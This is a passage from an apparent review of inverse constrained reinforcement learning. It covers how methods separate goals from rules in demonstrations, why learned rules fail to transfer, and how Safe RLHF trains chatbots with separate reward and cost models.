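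Making the class larger doesn't solve the problem, because a goal with enough freedom can account for the rule's effect on behaviour. In the earlier motorway example, the motorway is worth 2 and the employer caps its use at three mornings in four. If the class allows any value for the motorway, a value of 1.10 reproduces the driver's behaviour exactly. The divergence is then zero, so no behaviour is left to attribute to a rule, and the method misses the cap. The class also contains the true value of 2, but an agent that followed it without a cap would use the motorway on 88% of mornings. The method rejects that value because the agent's divergence from the observed behaviour is 0.05.

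The class must therefore be able to express the goal but unable to reproduce the effect of the rule. Choosing such a class for the tray was easy, because no reward for reaching a place can reproduce the effect of a limit on tilt. Choosing one is much harder when a driver's goal and rule both concern speed.

The remainder can also include arbitrary parts of the overall reward, because behaviour determines a reward only up to shaping. An example of shaping is the potential of 10 that gave the van 10 points for leaving the depot and took away 9 for returning. If the goal class can't express this shaping, returning to the depot gets a cost of 9. In an ordinary reward the two amounts cancel over a whole journey, but they don't cancel when a rule limits the cost of each step.

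### Goals as destinations

In *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019) assume that a goal is a place to reach and a rule is something that stays steady on the way. Their method, constraint-based Bayesian nonparametric inverse reinforcement learning, needs only one demonstration and a list of features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. It cuts the demonstration into segments and gives each its own goal and rules.

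The goal of a segment is a single state, with a reward of 1 for being there and 0 everywhere else. A rule keeps a feature f close to its average f̂ over the segment:

|f − f̂| ≤ ζ.

The researchers set the tolerance ζ by trial.

The method also infers the number of segments. Before accounting for how well the segments fit, an observation has probability m/(n − 1 + η) of belonging to an existing segment and η/(n − 1 + η) of starting a new one, where m is the number of other observations already in the segment, n is the total number of observations, and η controls how readily the method adds segments. With 100 other observations, the chance of a new segment is about 1 in 100,000 if η is 0.001 and 1 in 11 if η is 10.

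Within a segment, the method assumes that the probability of the demonstrator choosing an action rises exponentially with the action's long-run value, calculated with the rules making some states unreachable. The method repeatedly reassigns observations to segments and draws new goals and rules for each segment, then keeps the combination that comes up most often. To save time, it considers only goals that the demonstrator visited. It also gives each segment either a rule for every feature that stayed steady or no rules.

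In one simulated task, a robot had to slide a clamp along a pipe without touching it. Park and colleagues gave the method a single demonstration on a straight pipe and tested it from 100 starting positions on each of four pipes. It succeeded every time on the straight pipe and on one with a 90° bend. It succeeded 97 or 98 times on a pipe with a 180° bend and 95 or 98 times on one with several bends, depending on η. An earlier version that learned destinations but no rules never got past a bend, even with 17 destinations. A reward learned by maximum entropy worked 39 times on the 180° bend and never on the pipe with several bends. Staying aligned with the pipe helped on all four pipes, but destinations along the straight pipe were of little use on bent ones.

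Because a goal can only be a place, a lasting preference about how to get there has to become a rule. A driver who likes going at 30 holds that speed throughout town, so the method can infer a rule to stay close to 30, which forbids 20 as well as 40. If the driver also happened to stay in the left lane, that becomes a rule too, because the method adopts rules for all the steady features together. But if another driver obeys a real limit of 30 by driving at speeds that vary between 15 and 30, the speed isn't steady enough for the method to infer the limit.

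### Joint maximum likelihood

In *Distributed Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Systems*, Liu and Zhu (2022) instead look for the reward and cost that make the recorded actions most likely. In their setting, several experts work together, and several learners each see only some of the recordings. The learners share their estimates but not their recordings.

The learners start with two lists of features, one for the reward and one for the cost, and assume that each function is a weighted sum of the features on its list. The threshold is zero, so any state and action with a positive cost is forbidden. The method then solves two nested problems:

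- The inner problem takes the cost weights as fixed. It finds the most random policy that matches the experts' average reward features and their average cost. The multipliers of these matching conditions are the reward weights and the multiplier of the rule.
- The outer problem changes the cost weights to maximise Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ), where the sum runs over all the recorded actions and π is the policy from the inner problem.

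The two lists determine how the behaviour is divided. In the simulated grid experiment, the reward features measured distance from the goal. An expert's dislike of one square can therefore only appear as a cost, and with a threshold of zero, that cost bans the square.

Liu and Zhu swap the two levels in *Learning Multi-agent Behaviors from Distributed and Streaming Demonstrations*, a 2023 version for recordings that arrive one after another. The outer problem learns the reward, which can be a neural network, and the inner problem finds the cost function for that reward. They keep the cost linear because non-linear costs can make the problem ill-defined, and they prove that each reward then has exactly one best cost function.

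More than one pair can still be best, because a change in the cost can cancel a change in the reward. In the motorway example, values of 1.10, 2 and 5 for the motorway each have a unique best cost, and all three pairs fit equally well. A flexible reward, such as a neural network, makes this cancelling easier because it can imitate most cost features. Infinitely many pairs still fit the two-level problem, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge in a survey co-written by Shicheng Liu of Liu and Zhu.

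The guarantees don't resolve this either. Under Theorem 1 of the 2022 paper, all the learners end up with the same cost weights, and these come close to a stationary point of the likelihood, where no small permitted change to the weights improves the likelihood to first order. That point may be only a local maximum, and even at the global maximum many pairs can have the same likelihood. The bound on the remaining error is also loose. It is proportional to 1/√(log K), where K is the number of steps the method spends on each inner problem, so halving the bound from its value at 1,000 steps would take a trillion steps.

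The 2023 paper proves that the learners come to agree, that a measure of their average error shrinks, and, for linear rewards, that the reward they earn approaches the experts'. The method in Liu and Zhu's *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) first learns from related tasks what rewards and constraints are typical. Liu and Zhu prove that it gets close to a stationary point, and they quantify its generalisation error, which measures how well its learning carries over to a new task. These results concern optimisation or performance and do not show that the learners find the true goal and rule.

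The grid experiment shows how little good performance can depend on a correct goal. Three experts crossed a grid of 81 squares while avoiding obstacles and each other, and four learners received 10, 20, 30 and 40 recordings. The table compares the joint method with Scobee and Sastry's method and a version of it adapted to random environments, both of which received all 100 recordings and the true rewards.

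| Method | Given the true reward? | Reward earned, relative to the experts | Inferred constraints that were false | True constraints missed | Error in the reward weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Zhu (all four learners) | No | 94% | 0% | 18% | 75% |
| Scobee and Sastry | Yes | 58% | 18% | 24% | – |
| Adapted version | Yes | 89% | 9% | 12% | – |

The last column is the distance between the learned and true weights, divided by the size of the true weights. Setting every weight to zero would give an error of 100%, so 75% is not close, although Liu and Zhu describe the learned rewards as approaching the true ones. Some of the error may be harmless, because the experts followed an optimal policy and multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is optimal. Even so, an analyst who saw only the other columns would have no reason to suspect that the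 reward was so far off.

The joint method inferred no false constraints here, which fits its choice of features. Distance from the goal gives little information about individual obstacles, so the reward and the rule could rarely substitute for each other. The constraints the method missed were mostly bans on actions that the experts would rarely have taken anyway.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

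Most of the recent methods for learning constraints still do not learn the reward at the same time. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) assumes a known reward, and *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* assumes that the learner can observe the reward.

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) also takes the reward as given, although Jang and Park had helped develop transferable constraint learning. It looks for rules about order, such as "stay away from blue regions until you have reached a green one", and writes them in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. One part of the method searches for a formula that the experts' recordings satisfy and the robot's earlier attempts break. The other trains the robot to earn as much reward as possible under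 that formula. The two parts alternate. The search penalizes larger formulas, so the method uses simplicity to choose among rules but not to separate the rule from the goal.

Cho and colleagues compared this method with transferable constraint learning and four others on two navigation tasks, a wiping task and a task of fitting a peg into a shallow hole. In new environments, every baseline broke the rule in more than 85.9% of runs, except one that did better at wiping but often got stuck at the start. These results aren't strong evidence that transferable constraint learning split the behaviour wrongly. Its cost function depends only on the current state and action, so it can't express most rules about order, however it divides the behaviour between goal and rule. The measure was also strict, because a single bad step made the whole run count as a violation. By the same measure, the new method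 broke the rule in 63.3% of test runs with the peg.

The method by Shah and colleagues, from May 2026, does learn both. It needs the paths of a mixed group of experts, the number of types among them and a list of terrain features. It looks for the preferences and bans that together make the paths most likely, by repeating three steps:

1. It calculates how likely each path is to come from each type of expert.
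2. It adjusts each type's preferences, which are weights on kinds of terrain, to fit the paths that probably belong to that type.
3. It adds bans on single tiles that nobody visited, one at a time, as Scobee and Sastry's method does.

A preference therefore applies to every tile of a given terrain type, while a ban applies to a single tile. If all the experts dislike a particular grassy tile, perhaps because it is muddy, the method can't represent that as a preference and may ban the tile instead. Shah and colleagues warn that setting the threshold too low makes the method ban tiles that the experts merely disliked.

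On a grid of 25 tiles, the method inferred constraints with a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a version of Scobee and Sastry's method and 0.36 for ICRL. If every tile is either banned or not, an error of 0.027 means less than one wrong tile on average. The two baselines were at a disadvantage because they assume a single known reward, while the method was built for experts with different rewards.

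Learning the preferences of each type separately mattered less than this comparison suggests. In another test, Shah and colleagues mixed the paths of two types of expert and set the method to assume there was only one. Over 50 runs, precision fell from 0.869 to 0.857 and recall from 0.955 to 0.935, much less than the variation between runs. Both types avoided the forbidden water, so the method could find it even with a single set of preferences fitted to both. But both types also had a negative preference for water in the simulation, so the experiment can't show whether the method would distinguish a ban from a strong dislike that every expert shares.

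All of these methods need an assumption about what counts as a goal and what counts as a rule, because equivalent pairs fit the behaviour equally well. Different assumptions can divide the same behaviour in opposite ways. For example, given a recording of a driver who holds 30 through town, transferable constraint learning infers a preference for driving at 30 and no rule if its class of goals includes preferred speeds. From the same recording, Park and colleagues' method can infer a destination at the far end of town and a rule to stay near 30.

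## What goes wrong when a rule is learned as a preference, or a preference as a rule?

If a robot will only do the demonstrated job in the same place, the combined reward is usually enough to reproduce the behaviour, so it hardly matters which parts a method treats as preferences and which as rules. Some researchers therefore argue that learning the rule separately is an unnecessary complication.

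### The case for not separating them

The usual way to learn a constraint when the reward is known is to nest three searches, with the cost function outermost, then the multiplier, then the policy. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) points out that the search for the multiplier is often redundant, because a cost of 1 with a multiplier of 20 has the same effect as a cost of 20 with a multiplier of 1. If the class of possible cost functions includes every positive multiple of each of its members, the learner can fix the multiplier at 1 and learn the scale as part of the cost. Theorem 4.1 in the paper proves that this simpler problem has the same optimal value. The simpler problem is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, except that the learner starts from the known reward and learns only what to subtract from it.

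The researchers tested this on five simulated robots from the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, most of which are not allowed to move beyond a certain position. They trained each method for 5 million steps with each of five random seeds. They measured the violation rate, the share of runs with at least one violation, and the feasible reward, the reward the robot earns before its first violation. They summarised each measure with four statistics, including the mean and median.

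The main comparison was with MECL, which does adjust a multiplier. The basic version of the simpler method had a significantly lower violation rate on three of the four statistics. Its feasible reward was also generally higher, though not always significantly. An improved version earned significantly more feasible reward on all four statistics and had a significantly lower violation rate on three. Most of the improvement came from penalising any cost that the learner assigned to the expert's steps.

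The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the multiplier, because the two methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms. When Hugessen and colleagues rebuilt MECL with their own algorithm, it did badly, and they don't claim that their approach is always better. The results also varied a lot between seeds. But the experiments show that explicitly modelling a constraint isn't necessary for good behaviour in the training environment.

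### What happens when the stakes rise

In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare how two ways of storing a rule work in other environments when the original reward is known. One is a cost function with a threshold. The other is a reward correction, a number added to the reward of each state and action so that the expert's behaviour becomes optimal without any rule.

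Corrections need less data, at least according to the known bounds. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of samples that is enough to learn each is

correction: 4γ²R²SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)
cost: γ²σ²SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, R is the largest possible reward and ε is the permitted error. The second bound is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², apart from the constants. That factor is about 11 for γ = 0.7 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99.

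The extra samples are needed to find which of the actions the expert avoided would have earned more reward than the expert's own, since only those must have been forbidden. This is also why σ grows when the expert gives up very little by obeying. A gain of only a hundredth of a point from breaking a rule takes a lot of data to detect. Both formulas are upper bounds, and they measure error in different quantities, so they don't prove that a cost always takes more data to learn. In the experiments, however, corrections did converge faster.

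An example with two paths shows the weakness of corrections. The first path earns 2 points but passes through a forbidden state. The second earns 1 point and is allowed, so the expert takes it. A learner that stores the rule as a correction has to take more than 1 point off the first path. If it takes off 1.5, the first path scores 0.5, and the agent correctly chooses the second.

Now the environment changes so that the first path earns 2.5 and the second earns 0.5. With the same correction, the first path scores 1, so the agent takes it and goes through the forbidden state. An agent with a ban on that state would still take the second path, even though it earns only 0.5.

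A correction of k points works only while the forbidden path leads by less than k. The lead was 1 point in the original environment and 2 in the new one, so a correction of 1.5 works in the original but fails in the new one. A correction of 100 would have worked in both, but the expert's choice of path shows only that the correction must be more than 1.

Yue and colleagues also work through a version on a grid of ten cells, with a prize of 10 for reaching the far corner and a discount factor of 0.7. Where the routes divide, the short route through the forbidden cell is worth 4.9 and the detour 2.4. A correction of −3 lowers the short route to 1.9. In the new environment the prize is 20 and some moves on the detour are unreliable, so the short route is worth 6.8 even after the correction, against 4.0 for the detour. Even if every move on the detour were reliable, the agent would break the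 rule once the prize exceeded about 12, a rise of just over a fifth.

### What a learned cost guarantees

Yue and colleagues prove that a cost function doesn't have this weakness when the constraints are hard. They assume that at least one action is forbidden in both the old and new environments and earns more reward in both than what the expert does. Under their Lemma 5.2, any cost function that explains the expert's behaviour will keep an agent from taking such actions in the new environment, however much reward they earn there.

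The guarantee covers only actions in the overlap. A van driver who wants to go 50 but keeps to a limit of 30 passes up the speeds between 30 and 70. If the next driver wants to go 90, speeds from 30 to 150 are tempting, but the guarantee covers only those up to 70. Above 70, the result depends on what form the learner assumes the rule takes. A learner that has banned individual speeds may let the second driver go at 90, whereas one that has inferred "nothing above 30" will not.

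Their Theorem 5.3 gives the conditions under which a correction fails. In the original environment, the corrected value of the expert's action must be at least as high as that of any other action. In the new one, the value of a forbidden action must rise, relative to all the others, by more than it originally fell short. These conditions nearly restate what failure means, but the proof usefully divides the rise into three parts, which come from changes in the rewards, the dynamics and what the expert would do. For a cost function, only the last two matter, because a cost isn't measured against the reward.

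In tests on four grids of 49 cells, an agent had to reach a target without entering certain cells. The target was worth 1 in the original environments, where 5% of moves were random. In the new ones it was worth 2, 7, 7 or 15, depending on the grid, and 10% of moves were random. With both methods, agents learned to behave safely in the original environments. In the new ones, the agents with corrections entered forbidden cells on all four grids, while those with cost functions learned to avoid them and earned about as much reward as the expert.

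A sevenfold or fifteenfold rise in the prize is a severe test, but a smaller rise can also make the correction fail. In a further experiment on the first grid, which used a soft rule and changed only the prize, the correction kept the agent within the limit when the prize was 1, 1.2 or 1.4, but not at 1.6, 1.8 or 2. The cost function worked at all six values.

Yue and colleagues also tested the simulated HalfCheetah robot, again with a limit on how far back it may go. They raised the rewards by only 10% and added noise to what the robot senses. Again the correction stopped working and the cost function transferred better. The test can't show whether the rewards or the noise caused the failure.

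The guarantee is weaker for soft rules because an agent may visit a costly state if it does so rarely or late enough. A learned cost can then fail when the dynamics change. In one of the paper's examples, the threshold is 0.8 and the true cost of a cell is 1 (omitting a discount factor common to all the numbers). A learned cost of 0.85 also exceeds the threshold, so it correctly rules out the short route through the cell. The dynamics then change so that an agent taking this route enters the cell only 90% of the time. The expected true cost is now 0.9, which is still above the threshold, but the expected learned cost is only 0.765, so the agent takes the short route and breaks the rule.

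All of these results assume the original reward is known. If the assumed reward were wrong, the learned cost would also contain part of the old goal, and the agent would treat that part as a prohibition in every new task.

### Keeping the cost separate but learning it simply

Hugessen and colleagues say that their method loses nothing in transfer, but their paper and Yue and colleagues' paper are mostly about different uses of the same quantity. Yue and colleagues add the learned correction to the new reward at its old size, whereas Hugessen and colleagues recommend treating it as a cost in a new constrained problem and finding a new multiplier for it. In the example with two paths, the learner would store a cost of 1.5 for the forbidden state. With a threshold of zero, the algorithm would raise the multiplier until the agent avoided that state, however much reward the first path gave.

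This works only if the learned term is zero wherever the expert is allowed to go, and a correction may not be. For example, it could contain shaping or cancel the original reward completely, and either would create false prohibitions if the learner treated it as a cost. Hugessen and colleagues reduce this risk by discouraging negative costs and penalising costs on the expert's own steps. Their argument for transfer is reasonable, but their experiments test the learned cost only in the environment it came from.

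An engineer can learn a rule with the simpler method and still keep it as a rule. The problem arises when the engineer keeps only the combined reward, or reuses a penalty at its old size.

### When the rule is lifted or the dynamics change

A rule stored as a preference can also make an agent too cautious. An agent that learned to dislike a road because vans weren't allowed there will keep avoiding it after the ban ends.

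Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour establish what a learner needs to avoid such problems altogether. Unlike the two papers above, theirs takes the costs as known and infers the reward. Their Theorem 4.12 shows that all the rewards a learner might recover from one expert's behaviour lead to the same behaviour, under every possible threshold and under all dynamics close to the original, if and only if each of them equals the expert's true reward plus a constant. Besides the two conditions for replacing a rule with a penalty, the theorem assumes that the candidates include the true reward and that the agent's choices are noisy enough to give every action some probability, as exponential choice does.

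Requiring the new dynamics to be very close to the old doesn't help. However small the permitted change, there are two sets of dynamics within that limit that between them expose every reward that is wrong by more than a constant. In the depot example of shaping, the gains and losses no longer cancel if the van sometimes fails to reach the depot.

If the learner may choose any reward and there is more than one state, shaping alone makes the condition fail. Restricting the reward in advance avoids this if no combination of the reward's features can also be written as a combination of shaping and the rules' costs.

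The same paper measures what a learner loses by ignoring the rules. On the grid of 36 cells, two cells paid a reward of 0.5, and the agent could spend at most 2% of its time in each of two forbidden areas. The researchers gave the learners the expert's exact behaviour, so there was no sampling error. The learners differed in whether they knew the limits and in whether they could place rewards anywhere or only in the 20 cells along the edge, a restriction that satisfies the condition above. The table shows how far the agent fell short of the best achievable score under each learned reward, where the score counts both the true reward and the bonus for randomness.

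| Does the learner know the limits? | Where it can place rewards | Loss with the limits in force | Loss after the limits are lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Edge only | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Yes | Anywhere | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| No | Edge only | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| No | Anywhere | 0.01 | 0.59 |

In the last two rows, the learner that could place rewards anywhere did ten times better than the one restricted to the edge while the limits were in force, but twice as badly after they were lifted. Its extra freedom let it imitate the effect of the limits more closely by placing low rewards in and around the forbidden areas, and those low rewards remained after the limits were lifted. An engineer who chose the learner that better matched the expert would have picked the one that transferred worse.

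### When a preference is stored as a ban

An agent that learns a preference as a rule keeps to it whatever the stakes. This is safer in one sense than learning a rule as a preference, but the agent may give up a lot to follow the rule.

Suppose a van driver avoids a bumpy back road on ordinary days. The road would save 1 point per delivery, but the driver's dislike of it counts for 3 points against. On one day in twenty there is an urgent parcel, which makes the road worth 13 points, so the driver would take it and come out 10 points ahead. A robot that learned only from ordinary days, and stored the dislike as a ban, never takes the road. It loses 10 points on each urgent day, or half a point a day on average.

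If the road instead has a weight limit and the analyst has stored it as a dislike of 3 points, the robot also avoids the road on ordinary days. On urgent days it drives an overweight van over the road, because 13 is more than 3.

Both mistakes stay hidden while the road is worth less than 3 points and appear once it is worth more. An agent that learned a preference as a rule then avoids the road, and loses the road's value minus the 3 points of dislike. An agent that learned a rule as a preference takes the road, and the loss is whatever damage the breach does, which may have nothing to do with how many points the road was worth.

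An analyst who can't tell the two apart can still compare these losses. Let p be the probability that there is a weight limit, and let L be the loss from breaking it, minus what the robot gains from the short cut. On an urgent day, a robot that treats the road as banned loses an average of 10(1 − p) points, and a robot that treats it as merely unpleasant loses pL. Even if p is only 10%, the ban is the better choice when L is more than 90 points. The ban is clearly better for a bridge that might collapse, but probably wrong for a road where the worst outcome is an annoyed resident.

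Some real rules also have exceptions when the stakes are high enough. Glazier and colleagues ask whether people should always obey traffic rules or may break the speed limit in an emergency. If most drivers would exceed the limit to get an injured passenger to hospital, a robot that treats the limit as absolute is right that there is a rule but wrong about how strict it is.

Forbidding everything the expert didn't do is safe, but Yue and colleagues note that it sacrifices reward. They therefore also ask when a learned cost leads to nearly optimal behaviour in a new environment. Their Theorem 5.7 assumes that the true rule is the same in both environments and that every policy spends some time in each allowed state, which is true if journeys can start anywhere. Under these assumptions, the loss in the new environment is small if the dynamics are similar and the learned cost already works well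 with the new reward under the old dynamics.

It isn't clear how small, because the bound divides by a quantity that shrinks very fast. One of its factors is the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ). With the eight actions and discount factor of 0.7 in the paper's grids, this factor alone is 65,536. The theorem identifies what matters for transferring a rule, but an engineer could hardly use it to certify a robot.

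A wrong assumption about how the expert behaves also leads to false bans. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* assumes that the expert follows a known controller except where safety requires something else. The paper acknowledges that if the expert departs from this controller for any other reason, the method will treat the states that the expert skipped as forbidden. For example, if the controller takes the shortest road but the expert driver prefers the one along the river, the method will label the shortest road unsafe.

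### When the rule includes the vehicle's brakes

So far, the learner has known how the vehicle moves, and errors have moved between the goal and the rule. A learned rule can also absorb facts about the vehicle itself. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that this happens even when the learner works perfectly.

The failure set contains the states in which something has already gone wrong, such as a van touching a wall. The backward reachable tube contains those states and every state from which failure is inevitable, whatever the driver does. If disturbances such as wind are possible, a state belongs to the tube when the worst disturbance would make failure unavoidable.

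For a van heading straight for a wall, the tube depends on how quickly the van can brake, even though the failure set stays the same. At 30 miles an hour, a loaded van that slows down by 5 metres per second every second needs 18 metres to stop, so its tube begins 18 metres from the wall. An empty van that slows down by 8 metres per second every second needs only 11 metres, so its tube begins 11 metres from the wall.

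A learner can't tell from demonstrations whether a rule forbids only the failure set or the whole tube of states that lead inevitably to it. An expert who avoids the failure set must also avoid the tube, because entering the tube means failing later. Avoiding the tube also keeps the expert out of the failure set, because the tube contains it. The two rules therefore have the same best policies (Qadri and colleagues, Lemma 4.1).

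Their Theorem 4.2 shows which of the two a standard method will choose. The method first trains an agent without any rule but with a bonus for randomness, so that it visits every state, and then gives each state the cost

c(s) = log(ρ_agent(s) / ρ_expert(s)),

where ρ is how often the agent or the expert visits the state. The cost is infinite wherever the expert never goes. An expert who also behaves somewhat randomly will eventually visit every state outside the tube and none inside it, so the method forbids precisely the tube.

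The method makes the strong assumption that the expert goes everywhere it safely can. Qadri and colleagues say this is hard to guarantee in practice, though demonstrations of many tasks help. Where the demonstrations leave gaps, the method again forbids whatever the expert never visited.

Researchers tested the result on two versions of a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle while a disturbance pushed it about. The agile version could reverse at a speed of 0.9, slightly more than the disturbance could push it in any direction. The other could reverse at only 0.1. The researchers gave a constraint learner about 200 demonstrations from each car, with various starting points and destinations, and computed the true tubes separately. The learned rules resembled the tubes, and the less agile car's rule covered a visibly larger area than the obstacle. The researchers attributed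 some mistakes in the learned rules to parts of the space that the demonstrations didn't cover.

For the car that gave the demonstrations, a rule that keeps it out of situations where a crash is unavoidable is more useful than one that only forbids crashing, and it narrows the search for a good policy. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions* relies on this to train a filter that corrects unsafe actions.

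The learner has turned a limitation of the demonstrator into a prohibition for everyone, which causes problems when another vehicle follows the rule. If the empty van uses the loaded van's rule, it must stay at least 18 metres from any wall when travelling at 30 miles an hour, although 11 metres would be safe. In a narrow yard, it might find no permitted route.

Qadri and colleagues say that a rule from a moderately agile vehicle will also make a less agile one too cautious, but this doesn't follow from their definitions. They assume that the less agile vehicle's tube contains the other's. A less agile vehicle that stays safe never enters its own tube, so it never enters the smaller one inside it, and the borrowed rule doesn't prevent it from doing anything it could do safely. It still has to plan ahead, because a loaded van going at 30 miles an hour, 15 metres from the wall, isn't yet breaking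 the empty van's rule but is going to crash.

Earlier work was more optimistic about transfer. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Anwar and colleagues (2021) report that the constraints they learned carry over to new agents, including ones with different bodies. The two findings are compatible if the agents are agile enough. Qadri and colleagues note that constraint-learning research commonly uses agile systems, which can stop or turn away almost at once. The tube is then hardly larger than the failure set, so tests with such systems can't show whether a rule learned from a heavy vehicle would transfer.

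As a possible remedy, they suggest learning a separate rule from each of several vehicles and forbidding only the states that all of the rules forbid. With the two vans, this would give the empty van's rule, which still forbids driving at 30 miles an hour within 11 metres of the wall. The most agile demonstrator limits how closely the result can match the true failure set.

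## What happens when a reward model and a cost model learn from the same human judgements?

Most of the data so far have been recordings of behaviour, but a chatbot also learns from people's comparisons of answers, by training to earn high scores from a reward model. The goal is usually to be helpful and the rule is to avoid harm. Errors can also move between this goal and this rule.

### What one overall label reveals

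Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get into a locked car. One answer explains how and the other refuses. A judge finds the explanation 3 points more helpful, but gives it a cost of 2 because it could also help a thief. With a multiplier of 1 on the cost, the explanation's combined reward is 1 point higher than the refusal's, so under the Bradley–Terry model the judge prefers it with probability 0.73. A judge who finds the explanation only 1 point more helpful and sees no harm in it would also prefer it with probability 0.73.

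In general, the probability of preferring A to B is

σ(Δr − λΔc), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z),

where Δr and Δc are the differences in reward and cost, and λ is the multiplier. However many overall labels there are, they therefore reveal only the combined reward. If the developers knew which pairs of answers were equally harmful, the cost would cancel in those pairs and the labels would reveal the reward alone. But to find those pairs, they need separate information about harm.

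Clinicians can prefer one answer to another without judging it safer. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians chose between pairs of answers and rated the answers on several aspects of safety. Depending on the aspect, 39.0% to 46.0% of votes went to an answer that the clinician had rated no safer than the other. In 19.8% of votes, the chosen answer was rated no safer on any aspect. Some of these pairs may have been equally safe, so the figures don't show that the clinicians ignored safety, but the votes alone don't give a model enough information to identify which choices were based on safety.

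### Safe RLHF

In 2023, researchers at Peking University tried to solve this problem by asking about helpfulness and harm separately. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, added a constraint to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train a chatbot on people's judgements. Their method has four steps:

1. Annotators label each answer safe or unsafe, taking the question into account. A safe answer poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence and privacy violation.
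2. The annotators compare answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. A reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels.
4. The chatbot trains to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost below a threshold.

Training a model means making a number called the loss as small as possible. For the reward model, the loss on one pair is

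−log σ(R(y₁) − R(y₂)),

where R is the learned reward and y₁ is the more helpful answer. The loss is small when the model gives y₁ a much higher score.

The cost model's loss has two more terms:

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂)).

Here C is the learned cost, y₁ is the more harmful answer, and each s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The extra terms are necessary because comparisons depend only on differences in cost, so they can't determine where zero is. Dai and colleagues treat each safety label as a comparison with an imaginary answer on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. If the model gives an answer a cost of 2, its extra term adds 0.13 to the loss when the label is "unsafe" and 2.13 when it is "safe".

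The researchers would have preferred to require a cost of at most zero for every answer, but this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead. They trained the chatbot in three rounds, with thresholds of 0, −3 and −3. During each round, the multiplier changes according to

ln λ_new = ln λ + αλ × (average cost − threshold),

where α sets the speed. With λ = 1 and α = 0.01, an average cost 5 points over the threshold raises the multiplier to 1.05. When the average is below the threshold, the multiplier falls, but ever more slowly. If the average stays 1 point below, λ takes about 100 updates to fall from 1 to 0.5 and another 200 to reach 0.25. It approaches zero without ever getting there.

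Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers to their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the model more helpful.

### Did the separate questions help?

Annotators agreed with each other on 69.00% of the helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of the safety comparisons, but on only 61.65% when Dai and colleagues asked for one overall preference. The researchers checked a tenth of the work and agreed with at least 90% of the separate helpfulness and safety labels, but with less than 80% of the overall ones.

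The advantage of separate questions may be less general than these figures suggest. *Safe RLHF* took its annotation method from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier dataset by an overlapping team. Annotators for *BeaverTails* also answered separate questions, but they agreed on only 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons, about the same as for the single question in *Safe RLHF*. The two studies used different prompts and answers, so this comparison is only rough.

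Dai and colleagues also trained a chatbot on the overall labels. It became much more helpful but improved much less on harmlessness than the one with separate labels. The chatbot with overall labels also had no cost model or adjustable multiplier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

The researchers tested the multiplier on its own by keeping the separate models but subtracting the cost from the reward with a fixed weight. They tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100, and none worked as well as the adjustable multiplier. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the right multiplier should give the same best behaviour. The difference may have come from the course of training, or they may not have tried the right weight.

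Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) later made a closer comparison possible in *PKU-SafeRLHF* by collecting both overall and separate labels for the same questions and answers, 166,800 preference pairs in total. They used the labels to train three versions of Alpaca. The table shows how often each one beat its untrained version.

| Chatbot | Helpfulness, overall labels | Helpfulness, separate labels | Harmlessness, overall labels | Harmlessness, separate labels |
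|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

The chatbots with separate labels did better in every case, but by less than six percentage points. They again had the multiplier too, so the labels may account for only part of the difference.

### Where is zero?

The rule depends as much on where the cost is zero as on how the cost ranks answers. When people graded the safety of answers for PKU-SafeRLHF, the learned cost crossed zero between the grades they considered unsafe and those they considered safe. This is good evidence that the safety labels put the zero in the right place on average.

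But the position of zero also depends on who labels the data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared annotators by how consistently they judged harm. The more consistent half rated harm 13.19 points higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A cost model that learns from everyone's labels may therefore allow answers that the more consistent annotators would forbid.

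The cost model can also get individual answers wrong. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) tested Safe RLHF's cost model on a refusal to help someone get sensitive information from government databases. The refusal called social engineering dangerous and unethical. The cost model gave it a score of 0.70, which counts as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues think the model reacts to words such as "dangerous" without taking enough account of how the answer uses them.

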